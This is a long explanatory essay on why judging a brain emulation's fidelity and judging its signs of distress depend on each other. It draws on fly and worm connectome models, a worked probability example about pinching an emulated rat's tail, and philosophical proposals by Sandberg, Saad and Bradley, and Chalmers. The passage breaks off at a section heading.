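# The circularity between validating a brain emulation and validating signs of its distress

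## Brain emulation, fidelity and signs of distress

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by recreating its internal causal workings at a chosen level of detail. The biological brain it copies, called the original, may be the brain of one individual or the typical brain of a species. Researchers have built early models of this kind, none yet fully accurate, for a worm, the fruit fly, the larval zebrafish and parts of the rodent brain.

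An emulation that copied a brain closely enough might also copy its capacity for pain and fear, and whoever ran it would want to know when it was in distress. The usual signs of distress, such as cries, flinches, stress hormones and words, come from living animals and people, so they are evidence of distress in an emulation only to the extent that it works like a living brain. Yet one of the ordinary ways to check that it does is to see whether it behaves like the original, including whether it shows the same signs of distress.

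### Emulation and simulation

The usual definitions come from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who wrote a roadmap for whole brain emulation at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2008. In their usage a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics behind those results. They also give a formal version. Suppose a brain has an internal state $x(t)$, which changes with the input $I$ according to a rule $f$, and a second rule $g$ turns that state into an output $O$:

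$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))$, and $O(t) = g(x(t))$.

A computer model has a state $X$, a rule $F$ and an output rule $G$. The model simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it yields the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, $F$ is the same as the brain's rule $f$ when each model state is paired with one brain state. Sandberg and Bostrom doubted that any model could meet this strict standard for a brain, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences grow until the model and the brain diverge. They suggested a weaker standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

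In this notation, distress is a feature of $x$. An observer can see it only through the output channel $g$, which includes the body.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts the same distinction and illustrates it with a large language model (a program that learns to predict text) trained on one person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain. If someone asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the language model would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

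A model counts as an emulation in this sense because of how it works, which does not guarantee that it is accurate. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore separate the minimum features that make a model an emulation from its faithfulness, the degree to which its predictions match a biological reference. Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* sets demanding requirements for a biologically faithful emulation, including a verified wiring diagram of all neurons, connections that grow and disappear, interacting chemical signalling systems and a virtual body.

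### What goes into the model

Wiring is the part of a brain that neuroscientists measure best. They fix the brain chemically after death, cut it into sections some tens of nanometres thick and photograph the sections with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from one section to the next, and human proofreaders correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses (contact points) between them. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a connectome can be written as a matrix $A$, where $A_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, with a negative sign if neuron $j$ inhibits its targets. Some errors survive proofreading. Linssen and Koene (2025) point out in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that missed synapses could amount to lost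 memories, if brains store memories in synapses.

The connectome does not specify how each neuron behaves electrically. Most connectome-based models use a standard simplification, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which is a single point that adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. Real neurons are branching structures with dozens of kinds of ion channel, and more detailed models divide each cell into up to thousands of compartments. The best-known whole-brain fly model, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, has more than 127,000 neurons and gives them all the same resting voltage, threshold and time constant. Modelers also have to choose a time step, and Linssen and Koene note that if it is too long, the simulated neurons fire in artificial synchrony.

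Synapse strengths are harder still, because a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not the effect of each. Shiu and colleagues set the strength of every connection to $c \times A_{ij}$ and tuned $c$, a single constant for the whole brain, by trial and error. According to *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026), a synapse's size and cell type predict a good part of its effect in some cell classes, but similar-looking synapses can behave differently. Kording and colleagues propose training a program to estimate strengths from images that show a synapse's molecules as well as its shape. The training would need tissue in which both the molecules had been mapped and the electrical responses measured, and no such collection exists at the necessary scale. Some modellers instead adjust the unknown strengths until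 the network performs a chosen task, such as detecting motion, but Kording and colleagues object that the strengths may need refitting when the task changes.

A free parameter is a value that no measurement fixes, so a modeller must assume or fit it. Models have a great many free parameters, and quite different settings can produce the same activity.

Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how whole populations of neurons respond, over seconds or much longer. They include serotonin, noradrenaline and the opioid peptides, which all help to regulate pain or mood in mammals, so gaps in measuring or modelling them matter when looking for signs of distress. Zanichelli and colleagues count working fluorescent sensors for roughly 12 to 15 neuromodulators and neuropeptides, out of hundreds of modulatory signals. Most current models leave neuromodulation out. A map of dead tissue cannot show which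 neuromodulatory state the brain was in. Kording and colleagues think, however, that the receptors and transporters in the tissue could help narrow down how its neurons would respond in different states.

Finally, a brain needs a body and an environment. *The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026) describes models that join a neural controller to a biomechanical body. For the fruit fly, researchers have measured the skeleton and limbs fairly well, but they know much less about how a motor neuron's command becomes muscle force or how sense organs turn touch into nerve signals. Modellers often train an artificial neural network to fill those gaps. Older connectomes were little help because they omitted the nervous system's interaction with the rest of the body (The Transmitter, *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*). Modellers usually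 design the environment themselves, with simulated physics, a floor, and perhaps a light or a smell.

### Two questions about fidelity

Linssen and Koene define fidelity as how closely an emulation's characteristics match those of the person whose brain scans it was made from. In practice, fidelity depends on which characteristics one compares, and with whom.

Behavioural fidelity is how closely the emulation's outward behaviour matches the original's. In the Stroop test, for example, people must name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. An emulation has behavioural fidelity on that test if it hesitates as long as the original did and makes as many mistakes. Internal fidelity is how closely the emulation's internal activity, and its response to interventions, match the original's. If an experimenter silences one neuron in a fish and the same neuron in the model, the remaining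 activity should change in the same way in both. A benchmark called ZAPBench already provides a weaker check for the larval zebrafish by scoring models on how well they forecast the activity of more than 70,000 recorded neurons.

A simulation can behave realistically without faithfully emulating a nervous system. Brunton and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected a worm's neural wiring to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. They obtained highly realistic fly walking, although nothing in the worm's nervous system controls legs.

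An emulation's fidelity can also be judged against either a species or an individual. An emulation with species-typical fidelity does what members of the species generally do. One with fidelity to an individual also reproduces that individual's distinctive traits, so that, in Sandberg and Bostrom's example, somebody who knew a particular animal could recognise it in the emulation. Linssen and Koene give the example of a person with dyslexia, whose emulation should have dyslexia too. An emulation that read fluently would still be a good emulation of a human, but not of that person. Similarly, an emulation of a person with chronic pain should have chronic pain.

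Linssen and Koene treat even a comprehensive set of tests as necessary but not sufficient, whichever standard applies. A particular weakness of tests of neural activity is that nobody can yet say in general what a given pattern of firing means.

### Where the field stands

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues as the first on its scale in almost twenty years, and says a human emulation is likely a few decades away. In a short summary of the project, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), the team names the shortage of good experimental data, ahead of hardware and algorithms, as the main barrier to better models. The computing figures support this for small animals. Schons writes that a modern laptop can run a model the size of an insect's brain, but that a basic model at human scale needed about 14,000 graphics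 processors and still ran 120 times slower than real time.

Brain emulation lacks adequate recordings of living brains, which are needed both to set a model's free parameters and, using activity the modeller has held back, to test the result. Zanichelli and colleagues count a brain as whole if at least 90 per cent of its neurons are present, and by that measure nobody had recorded a whole brain at single-neuron resolution in any species. The closest were the larval zebrafish, at about 80 per cent, and the worm *C. elegans*, at about half. The figure was around 2 per cent for the mouse and close to zero for humans. Most of these recordings use calcium imaging, which makes neurons glow as calcium flows into them. It typically yields between 1 and 30 images a second, too few to catch many of the individual electrical pulses, or spikes. The recordings last minutes or hours, usually with the animal's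 head held still. Longer passive recordings would not be enough to show what one neuron does to another, because an experimenter generally has to stimulate the first and watch the second.

Work published in 2026 has narrowed the gap. *Voltage imaging of neurons distributed across entire brains of larval zebrafish* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured voltage directly, scanning the brain about 200 times a second, and obtained traces from roughly a quarter of its neurons. The team had hoped to get a signal from every neuron, but only that quarter gave acceptable ones, according to MIT's *High speed microscopy reveals electrical activity across brain*. Recordings that cover more neurons are still slow. One dataset used in *Neuronal Identity as an Organizational Basis for Analyzing Neural Population Dynamics* (2026) covers some 77,000 of perhaps 100,000 neurons in each of three larvae,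 at two images a second for about 70 minutes. Researchers cannot yet capture most of the neurons and most of their spikes in the same recording.

Mapping of the brain's wiring has advanced faster. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) announced a complete map of the male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. The announcement prompted a burst of online demonstrations of flies apparently playing video games, but Mineault found that most had no working loop from sensation to movement. Januszewski and Jain also describe a preliminary dataset that combines activity and wiring from the same larval zebrafish. Such paired data are very rare, and without them a modeller has to combine one animal's wiring with another's activity.

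Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately left consciousness and ethics out of their survey. Their scales for rating an emulation cover features such as wiring, cell types, timing, learning and the complexity of behaviour, but not pain or mood.

### Distress and its markers

Distress is a state that is unpleasant for the one who is in it, whether from pain, fear or low mood. Pain is the best studied of these sources. The International Association for the Study of Pain defines it, roughly, as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience of the kind associated with actual or potential damage to the body. By that definition a person can have pain without an injury, as amputees can in a missing limb. Pain is distinct from nociception, the nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli, which can continue under general anaesthesia in a patient who feels nothing. "Suffering" is a looser word that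 people mostly use for severe or prolonged distress, so few would say that a painful pinprick causes it. The word also covers grief and despair that have no bodily cause.

No instrument measures any of these states directly, so observers rely on distress markers, which are observable signs that they take as evidence. A marker is useful only after calibration, which means learning how reliable it is from cases where the true state is known on other grounds. Thermometer makers similarly calibrate against the known temperatures of melting ice and boiling water.

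| Class of marker | Example | What observers calibrate it on |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Limping, crying out, a tightened face | Animals of the same species before and after a procedure that hurts people |
| Bodily response | A racing heart, a rise in the stress hormone cortisol | The same comparisons, and people who rate their pain while instruments take readings |
| Neural pattern | A pattern in brain scans during painful heat | Volunteers' ratings of the heat |
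| What an animal gives up to escape | A hermit crab leaving its shell after electric shocks | The animal's other choices, which reveal how much it values the shell |
| Response to painkillers | Lame chickens eating more of a feed that contains a painkiller | Patients who report relief from the same kind of drug |
| Verbal report | A score from 0 to 10 | Burns, falls and other shared situations in which people learn to use the word "pain" |

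These classes of evidence depend on one another. To build a scale of facial expressions for mice, researchers compared the animals' faces before and after injections of irritants, then checked whether painkillers reversed the change. But those drugs were known to be painkillers because patients had said that they felt better after taking them. Brain-scan patterns also depend on people's ratings. Choices in which an animal gives something up to avoid harm depend less on human reports, and they help to rule out a simple reflex. If a crab that receives a shock abandons a poor shell more readily than a good one, it is weighing the shock against the quality of the shell. Whether the shock feels bad to the crab is a further inference. Bodily responses are often the least specific, since exercise and excitement also raise the heart rate and cortisol.

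An emulation has several of these markers only if the modeller has built the parts that produce them. There is no cortisol without simulated adrenal glands, and simulated morphine does nothing in a model without opioid receptors. Verbal report requires an emulated human. Someone looking for distress in one of today's fly models has very little to go on beyond the movements of a simulated body and the activity of simulated neurons.

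## The circular argument, premise by premise

In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Anders Sandberg imagines pinching the tail of a laboratory rat, which squeals and runs off, and then putting on virtual-reality gloves and pinching the tail of a simulated rat. He asks whether the second pinch is morally as bad as the first. To answer, we would first need to know whether a squeal shows that the simulated rat is in pain, and whether silence shows that it is not.

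The difficulty takes the form of a short argument:

1. A distress marker is evidence of distress only where the link between state and marker that observers found in biological brains still holds.
2. In an emulation, the link holds only if the parts that carry it are faithful to the original.
3. Modellers judge whether those parts are faithful partly by whether the emulation behaves like the original, and that behaviour includes distress behaviour.
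4. So modellers rely on the marker to show that the emulation is faithful, and on the emulation's faithfulness to show that they can trust the marker.

Even if the argument holds, people might still be able to learn whether an emulation is in distress, but they would need evidence of its fidelity other than its distress behaviour.

### What each premise claims

Premise 1 concerns how far a calibration made on one system applies to another. Observers learned what a squeal means from living rats, in which something unpleasant usually causes it. A toy dog may play a recorded whimper when a child pulls its tail. Even if the recording came from a real dog in pain, nobody thinks the toy is hurt, because it lacks whatever caused the original whimper. An observer sees the output $O$ and wants to know about the state $x$. Studies of rats show how the two are related when the rat's own rules, $f$ and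 $g$, connect them. An emulation runs on $F$ and $G$, so the findings from rats apply to it only as far as these match $f$ and $g$.

The premise needs a qualification. An emulation might have its own route from distress to crying, unlike any animal's, and its cries would then be evidence of distress too. But researchers would have to establish that link without relying on animal studies.

Premise 2 is about the parts of the animal that the link depends on. For a squeal, these include the pressure sensors in the tail, the spinal cord, the brain regions that make a pinch unpleasant, a midbrain region called the periaqueductal grey that helps to trigger calls, and the muscles of breathing and the larynx. A model could be excellent at seeing, walking and learning mazes and still have a fault in any of these parts.

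It is also unclear how detailed a faithful part has to be. Zanichelli and colleagues list glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones, ion concentrations and gap junctions (direct electrical contacts between cells) among the things that might matter, and say their relative importance is uncertain. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) summarises a deeper doubt raised by the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum. If consciousness depends on how neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms, an emulation might have to copy the brain below the level of whole neurons to have any chance of being conscious. In that case, a model could match every neuron's firing and still lack something consciousness requires.

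Premise 3 draws support from Linssen and Koene, who want emulations to succeed. They treat fidelity as a match with the original and propose tests that score error rates, reaction times and self-report. A tester may therefore ask the emulation how it feels and compare its answer with what the original would have said.

*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains for possible revival, contains a more extreme version. One respondent wrote that a faithful emulation of somebody enthusiastic about surviving in this way would go on expressing enthusiasm "by definition of faithful emulation". By the same reasoning, a faithful emulation screams by definition whenever its original would. Screaming at the right moment is then part of being faithful, so nobody can establish fidelity first and then use it to decide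 whether to believe the scream.

Comparison with the original also fails in situations the original never faced. Linssen and Koene expect the move out of a biological body to change a person's needs, desires and goals, and they suggest testing straight after the upload to limit the confusion. But if a new emulation wakes up and screams, the original's past behaviour cannot show whether the emulation is faulty or an accurate copy of somebody horrified to wake up inside a computer.

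The word "partly" in premise 3 leaves open how much distress behaviour counts in judging fidelity. The argument is completely circular if a modeller uses distress behaviour alone and not circular if the modeller never looks at it, and most practice will fall somewhere between. The sociologist Harry Collins called a version of this problem in physics the experimenters' regress, and the philosopher Hasok Chang traced another in the early history of thermometers.

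A modeller can read every variable in a running emulation, which nobody can do with a living brain. This partly supports the claim in *The Mousing Problem* (2026), a preprint written after the company Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body, that digital suffering has moved from philosophy to empirical measurement. But reading the variables does not show which ones amount to distress. Modellers would have to learn that from animals and people, and applying it to the emulation requires the same match between brain and model.

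### Pinching the emulated tail

The following example, which uses invented numbers, shows how much an observer can learn from a squeal. An experimenter is about to pinch the tail of an emulated rat and considers four hypotheses. The emulation may be faithful, so the pinch distresses it and it squeals. Its output may be blocked, so it is distressed but silent. Its affect may be missing, so it is neither distressed nor heard to squeal. Or it may give a false alarm, squealing without distress. For simplicity, each hypothesis predicts a squeal or silence with certainty.

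| Hypothesis | Before the pinch | After a cry | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful: distressed, cries | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Output blocked: distressed, silent | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Affect missing: undistressed, silent | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| False alarm: undistressed, cries | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| *Total probability of distress* | *0.6* | *0.8* | *0.4* |

A cry rules out the two silent hypotheses. The remaining probabilities, 0.4 and 0.1, add up to 0.5, and dividing each by 0.5 gives 0.8 for a faithful emulation and 0.2 for a false alarm. After silence, the same calculation gives 0.4 for blocked output and 0.6 for missing affect.

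The emulation's silence after the pinch shows that it is faulty and lowers the total probability of distress from 0.6 to 0.4. But the odds of blocked output to missing affect are 2 to 3 both before and after the pinch. The experimenter has therefore learned nothing about whether the fault is in the emulation's feelings or in its ability to express them, which anyone deciding whether to stop the experiment would need to know.

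A cry has the same weakness. After the cry, the faithful hypothesis is four times as probable as the false alarm, but it was already four times as probable before. If the experimenter had started with 0.1 for faithful and 0.4 for false alarm, the same cry would have left only a 0.2 probability of distress. The interpretation of the cry depends entirely on the ratio between these starting probabilities, which the cry cannot change.

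Here the circle can also lead an experimenter to count the same evidence twice. The experimenter may fairly treat the cry as a passed test of fidelity and raise the probability of a faithful emulation from 0.4 to 0.8. But it would be wrong to then conclude that the cry is stronger evidence of distress than it first seemed because the emulation passed the test. The figure of 0.8 already includes everything the cry can contribute.

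To tell blocked output from missing affect, the experimenter needs an observation that is more likely under one hypothesis than the other. Activity in the emulated affective circuits might serve. Suppose a pattern typical of a hurt rat would appear with probability 0.9 if only the output were blocked, and 0.1 if the affect were missing. Seeing the pattern in a silent emulation would then change the odds in favour of distress from 2:3 to 6:1. However, both probabilities depend on how well a sign calibrated on living rats works in this emulation, so premise 2 applies to them as much as it did to the squeal.

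### Other minds and ordinary uncertainty

The circle is narrower than the problem of other minds, the sceptical puzzle of how anyone can know that anybody else has experiences. That puzzle applies to a neighbour as much as to a computer. The circle would remain even if the sceptic were fully answered and we knew that any system organised exactly like a rat's brain feels whatever the rat feels. The experimenter with the silent emulation would still not know whether the emulation is organised like a rat's brain.

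The sceptical puzzle applies to real rats too, but the circle does not arise in the same form. Whatever connects pain to squealing in a rat existed before anyone wanted to use squeals as evidence. In an emulation, people build that connection, fill the gaps with assumptions, and adjust the emulation until it squeals properly.

Collecting more data of the same kind does not break the circle. Ordinary measurement error shrinks with repetition, so the average of a hundred readings from a shaky thermometer is better than a single reading. But if the emulated rat is silent after one pinch, it will be silent after a thousand under both the blocked-output hypothesis and the missing-affect hypothesis, and the odds will still be 2 to 3. The extra pinches may also hurt the rat.

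### Building fidelity from measured parts

One objection is to premise 3. Engineers predict how a bridge will carry a load from tests of its steel, without having to test the bridge itself. Modellers could likewise measure neurons and synapses one by one and assemble the emulation from those measurements according to the connectome, without consulting its distress behaviour. Sandberg's definition of emulation, which Chomanski quotes, supports this idea. If the model copies the brain's internal causal structure at some level, the higher functions should follow from the lower ones without further adjustment. A squeal from such an emulation would be a prediction from its parts, and the modeller could trust it for the same reason that people trust the engineer's prediction.

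Measuring every relevant part and showing that each one works as its biological counterpart does would, in principle, break the circle, because the evidence for fidelity would not depend on the marker. Koene (2025), in *From Structure to Self*, is fairly optimistic about how near modellers are to this, writing that researchers can now record from every neuron in certain small species, such as *C. elegans* and larval zebrafish, and that complete connectomes exist for the worm and the fruit fly. By the stricter standard of Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody had yet recorded a whole brain in any species. Neither recordings nor connectomes supply the strength of each synapse, and modellers often fit the missing values to the activity or behaviour of the whole system.

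Even with better measurements, modellers would have to decide which parts to include, because neuroscientists don't know what can safely be left out of a brain. To find out whether glial cells matter, a modeller might build the emulation with and without them and compare what the whole system does. Linssen and Koene argue that nobody can tell in advance which level of detail is adequate, so functional tests of how well the emulation matches the original have to guide the choice. They also warn that simplifications with subtle individual effects could have large effects in combination, which checking each part separately might miss.

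The objection still matters in the tail-pinch example. Suppose the modeller directly stimulates the emulated periaqueductal grey and the emulated rat squeals. The route from the midbrain to the larynx evidently works, which makes blocked output less likely. If the weight on blocked output falls from 0.2 to 0.02 while the weight on missing affect stays at 0.3, the probability of distress given silence after a pinch falls from 40 per cent to about 6 per cent. The test requires no assumption about what the emulation feels. However, such a large reduction in the weight needs justification, because a block could also lie further upstream, between the affective circuits and the midbrain, where the test does not reach.

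In practice, the argument is weakest for reflexes and muscles, which researchers can test piece by piece. It is strongest for the systems that regulate pain and mood, because they rely heavily on neuromodulators, which current recordings mostly miss.

### Sandberg's principle of assuming the most

Another response is to stop looking for signs of distress. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposed judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. His "principle of assuming the most", quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, holds that people should suppose an emulation may have any mental property its original has, and treat it as the original would deserve. He told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that he preferred to be safe because he expected no agreement on whether software can suffer and no easy way to prove it. Under this principle, researchers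 would not need to interpret the emulated rat's squeal, because they would pinch its tail only for a reason that would justify pinching a real rat's.

The principle works well for that decision. It errs on the safe side, because if the emulation turns out to lack affect or to give false alarms, the researchers lose a few experiments and no rat is hurt. It also protects an emulation whose output is blocked, which a researcher waiting for a squeal would have kept pinching.

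Treating an emulation as one would treat its original works less well when the copy is faulty in a way that adds distress. Imagine an emulated rat whose spinal cord lacks some of the inhibition that normally damps pain signals. It is in constant pain, even though it is uninjured and lies in a clean simulated cage. Researchers who treated it like its original would leave it alone, because a healthy rat in a clean cage needs no painkillers. To do better, they would have to detect that something was wrong.

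Sandberg told Live Science that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations, which people would have a duty to look after, and BioEdge quotes his worry about large numbers of emulated "patients" with no realistic chance of a cure. In the Ars Technica interview he allowed that software might experience something worse than suffering. Linssen and Koene add the possibility that cheap, low-fidelity emulations could develop mental disorders that do not exist in nature. These possibilities are a problem for a rule that takes the original as its guide, because the original's capacities no longer limit how badly off an emulation could be.

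A defender could reply that "assuming the most" should cover the damage as well, so that researchers assume an emulation is in pain whenever the damage might cause it. But any emulation of uncertain fidelity might be in constant pain, so this rule would require researchers either not to run it or to keep it permanently under simulated anaesthesia. Some people may accept that, but the rule is much more demanding than treating an emulated rat like a rat, and it would forbid much of the research that could make emulations more faithful.

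Trying to prevent an emulation's pain leads to the same circularity. Sandberg suggested to Live Science that researchers might give emulated animals virtual painkillers or leave out their pain systems. A vet can watch whether a real rat's face relaxes after an injection, but in an emulation whose output may be blocked, a relaxed face is no evidence that the drug works. Leaving out the pain system raises the same question, because someone has to check that this removed the distress and not just its expression. It also does nothing to prevent fear or low mood.

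The principle also has an exception. According to Ars Technica, Sandberg would treat an emulation like the corresponding animal "absent countervailing evidence", and he gave internal electrical activity unlike the real animal's as an example of such evidence. To use the exception, someone has to judge the emulation's internal fidelity. Even then, activity unlike a healthy rat's could mean that the emulation feels nothing or that it feels something worse than the rat would. Only the first possibility would justify withdrawing protection.

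Sandberg does not claim that precaution answers the factual question. He told Live Science that progress on it might require a human emulation whom people could ask, "Do you feel conscious? And are you in pain?" The answer would be worth having, but it would also be a distress marker calibrated on biological people. Its value would depend on how faithfully the emulation had copied the connection between what the original person felt and what they said.

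### Access, Monitor, Prevent

In 2022 the philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley proposed a more ambitious way round the problem, which is to infer experience from functional organisation. This is the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts, inputs and outputs, whatever the parts are made of. Under their strategy, Access, Monitor, Prevent, people may create an advanced digital system only if a series of small replacements could in principle turn it into a normally functioning human while preserving its fine-grained functional organisation at every step. They call such a system functionally connected to a human and argue that its experiences would be much like that human's. Its operators would monitor its functional states and keep it out of any that go with suffering in people, for instance by shielding it from painful stimuli. Saad and Bradley consider whole brain emulation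 an especially promising way to build such systems.

The step from function to experience rests on an argument that comes from Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red or the throb of a headache. Chalmers's main example is colour, but he holds that the argument works equally well against copies that feel nothing, so a headache will do:

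1. Suppose, in order to refute it, that a silicon copy has exactly the same functional organisation as a person with a throbbing headache, but feels no headache.
2. Imagine a series of systems between the person and the copy. At each step, chips that do exactly the same job replace up to a tenth of the original brain.
3. The headache is present at one end and absent at the other. Ten unnoticeable changes cannot add up to so large a difference, so somewhere in the series two neighbours must differ noticeably in what they feel.
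4. Take the more biological of those two neighbours. Install in its head, as a backup, the silicon circuit that distinguishes the other, with a switch that passes control between the neural circuit and the silicon one.
5. Flip the switch. By supposition the headache now fades or disappears. Flip it back and the headache returns.
6. The person notices nothing. The two circuits do the same job, so the rest of the brain carries on as it would have done anyway, with no surprise, no new thought and no remark.
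7. It is very implausible that a rational person who is paying attention to a headache could fail to notice it coming and going. So the supposition in step 1 is probably false, and the copy has a headache too.

Chalmers offers this as a plausibility argument, not a proof. He points out, for example, that it does not rule out differences too small to notice. Saad and Bradley accept that limit and conclude only that the copy's experiences would not be *very* different from the person's. That may be enough for the purpose of preventing severe suffering.

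The argument needs exact functional copying from the start. If the silicon circuit does a slightly different job from the neural one, flipping the switch changes the signals that reach the rest of the brain. The person might then remark that the headache has eased, which would not be strange. Or the silicon circuit might damage the system that registers changes in pain, in which case the headache could double without the person saying anything. That would not be absurd either, since people with some kinds of brain damage are badly wrong about their own experiences. Chalmers mentions patients who are blind and deny it, and he restricts his claim to rational systems whose mechanisms are unimpaired. With an imperfect copy, there is no absurd result to reason back from. Chalmers writes that if a silicon system does not duplicate the original's organisation, his principle "does not even come into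 play".

His standard for duplication is strict. The two systems must have corresponding parts with corresponding possible states, and those states must depend on one another in precisely the same way. The systems must also be in corresponding states at the time, because a sleeping twin does not share one's experiences. The match must be fine enough to fix everything the system is *disposed* to do, not only what it did during a set of tests. Sandberg and Bostrom's weaker standard tolerates errors smaller than the brain's own noise. That might well be enough for the argument, since a person's brain is noisy from one moment to the next without any apparent upheaval in experience, but someone would have to show it. Saad and Bradley discuss relaxing their test to allow coarser copies, and leave open how coarse a copy could be before the argument fails.

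The dancing qualia argument does not apply to the blocked output or missing affect in the tail-pinch example, because both are departures from the rat's functional organisation. At most, it can reduce the 0.1 for a false alarm. Part of that figure may come from a suspicion that a perfect functional copy would cry but feel nothing because it was made of silicon, and if Chalmers is right, that part can be removed. The rest comes from the possibility that the emulation's crying is intact but its affective circuits are not, which the argument does not address.

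Philosophers also dispute the argument itself. Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima, in *Let's Dance!*, argue that it relies on an equivocation. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that the principle Chalmers defends could be true even if every conscious system were made of neurons, glia and the like, because the laws of nature may prevent other materials from having the right organisation. Another objection is that people's judgements about their own experience might be reliable in ordinary life but unreliable once surgeons have replaced parts of their brains.

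That last objection comes close to premise 1. In the dancing qualia argument, the person's failure to notice a change counts as evidence that nothing changed, which assumes that the link between feeling and noticing survives the replacement of neurons with chips. Chalmers replies that the molecules in everybody's brain are constantly changing while the functions stay the same. If experience could change drastically without a change in function, it might be doing so in all of us now, and the only reason to think otherwise is that we would notice. This is persuasive where function stays the same, but an emulation whose function has changed may also have lost the ability to notice changes in its experience.

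Saad and Bradley recognize that checking for an exact copy would be hard. Building the series of intermediate systems would be infeasible, and would also mean creating systems that their strategy forbids until they have passed the check. They therefore look to theoretical checks, such as evidence from neuroscience, biochemistry and computer modelling that each digital neuron does what its biological counterpart does. This is the part-by-part route again, and it depends on the same missing measurements. If those checks succeed, the strategy will have a good answer to the circular argument for emulations of ordinary people. It would not yet cover the rat, because Saad and Bradley start from normally functioning humans and leave other animals for future work.

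## Worm and fly models as a test of behavioural validation

Nobody has measured every relevant part of any nervous system, so modellers judge a model largely by comparing it with the living animal. They have made the most progress with the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and the fruit fly, which has well over 100,000. Nobody built these models to study distress, but they are the best available evidence on whether behaving like the animal is a sign that a model also works like it internally. Anyone who takes an emulation's cries as evidence of distress has to assume that it is.

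### A fly brain with one free parameter

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, published the whole-brain fly model in which one tuned constant, $c$, scales every synapse count. Each of its leaky integrate-and-fire neurons follows two equations, written here for neuron $i$:

$\dfrac{dv_i}{dt} = \dfrac{g_i - (v_i - V_{\text{rest}})}{T}$, and $\dfrac{dg_i}{dt} = -\dfrac{g_i}{\tau}$.

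Here $v_i$ is the neuron's voltage and $g_i$ is the input it has recently received. The voltage drifts towards its resting value of −52 millivolts with a time constant $T$ of 20 milliseconds, and the input fades with a time constant $\tau$ of 5 milliseconds. Whenever neuron $j$ fires, $g_i$ jumps by $c \times A_{ij}$, where $c$ is 0.275 millivolts and $A_{ij}$ is the signed synapse count from the connectome. If $v_i$ reaches −45 millivolts, neuron $i$ fires and its voltage returns to rest. With these values, a single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire, so a neuron usually needs several inputs close together in time.

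The modellers took every value except $c$ from earlier measurements or models. They chose $c$ so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis (the fly's feeding tube), reached about 80 per cent of its maximum firing rate. So $c$ is the only value fitted to behaviour, and because the model has no body, its "behaviour" is the firing of neurons such as MN9.

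The team tested the model by activating or silencing its neurons and then doing the same in living flies, mostly with optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light. The experiments matched 91 per cent of the model's 164 predictions.

That score depends heavily on one experiment, in which the team activated each of 106 cell types and watched whether the proboscis lifted. The model predicted that 11 types would lift it, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did. The model was therefore right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. But only 14 types lifted the proboscis, so always predicting "no" would have been right 87 per cent of the time. On its predictions outside this screen, the model was right 84 per cent of the time.

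Some of the individual successes are more impressive than the overall result. Earlier work had suggested that a little-understood group of taste neurons, called Ir94e, attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding but could not stop it when the sugar signal was strong. When the team activated them in living flies, the flies were less willing to extend the proboscis to weak sugar water but still did so for strong sugar water, as the model predicted. The model also did well on grooming, which was not used to tune it. One group of touch neurons in the antennae makes 78 synapses onto a neuron that triggers grooming, yet in the model it failed to excite that neuron strongly. Recordings from flies showed the same result, which could not have been predicted from the synapse count alone.

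Shiu and colleagues also checked that the model's response depended on the connectome. They randomly shuffled the connection strengths, keeping their overall distribution, and repeated the sugar experiment. MN9 responded in 1 of 100 shuffled networks, compared with every time using the real strengths.

Most of the failures come from the model's simplifications. Its neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting one has no effect, and the model got some inhibitory cell types wrong. It also leaves out neuromodulators, so it missed the role of a cell type that probably signals with a neuropeptide. The modellers assumed that glutamate, which about a quarter of the fly's neurons release, inhibits its targets. When they assumed the opposite, many predictions still held, but bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding. Refusing bitter food is the closest thing in this model to a reaction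 to something unpleasant.

### Right answers by wrong routes

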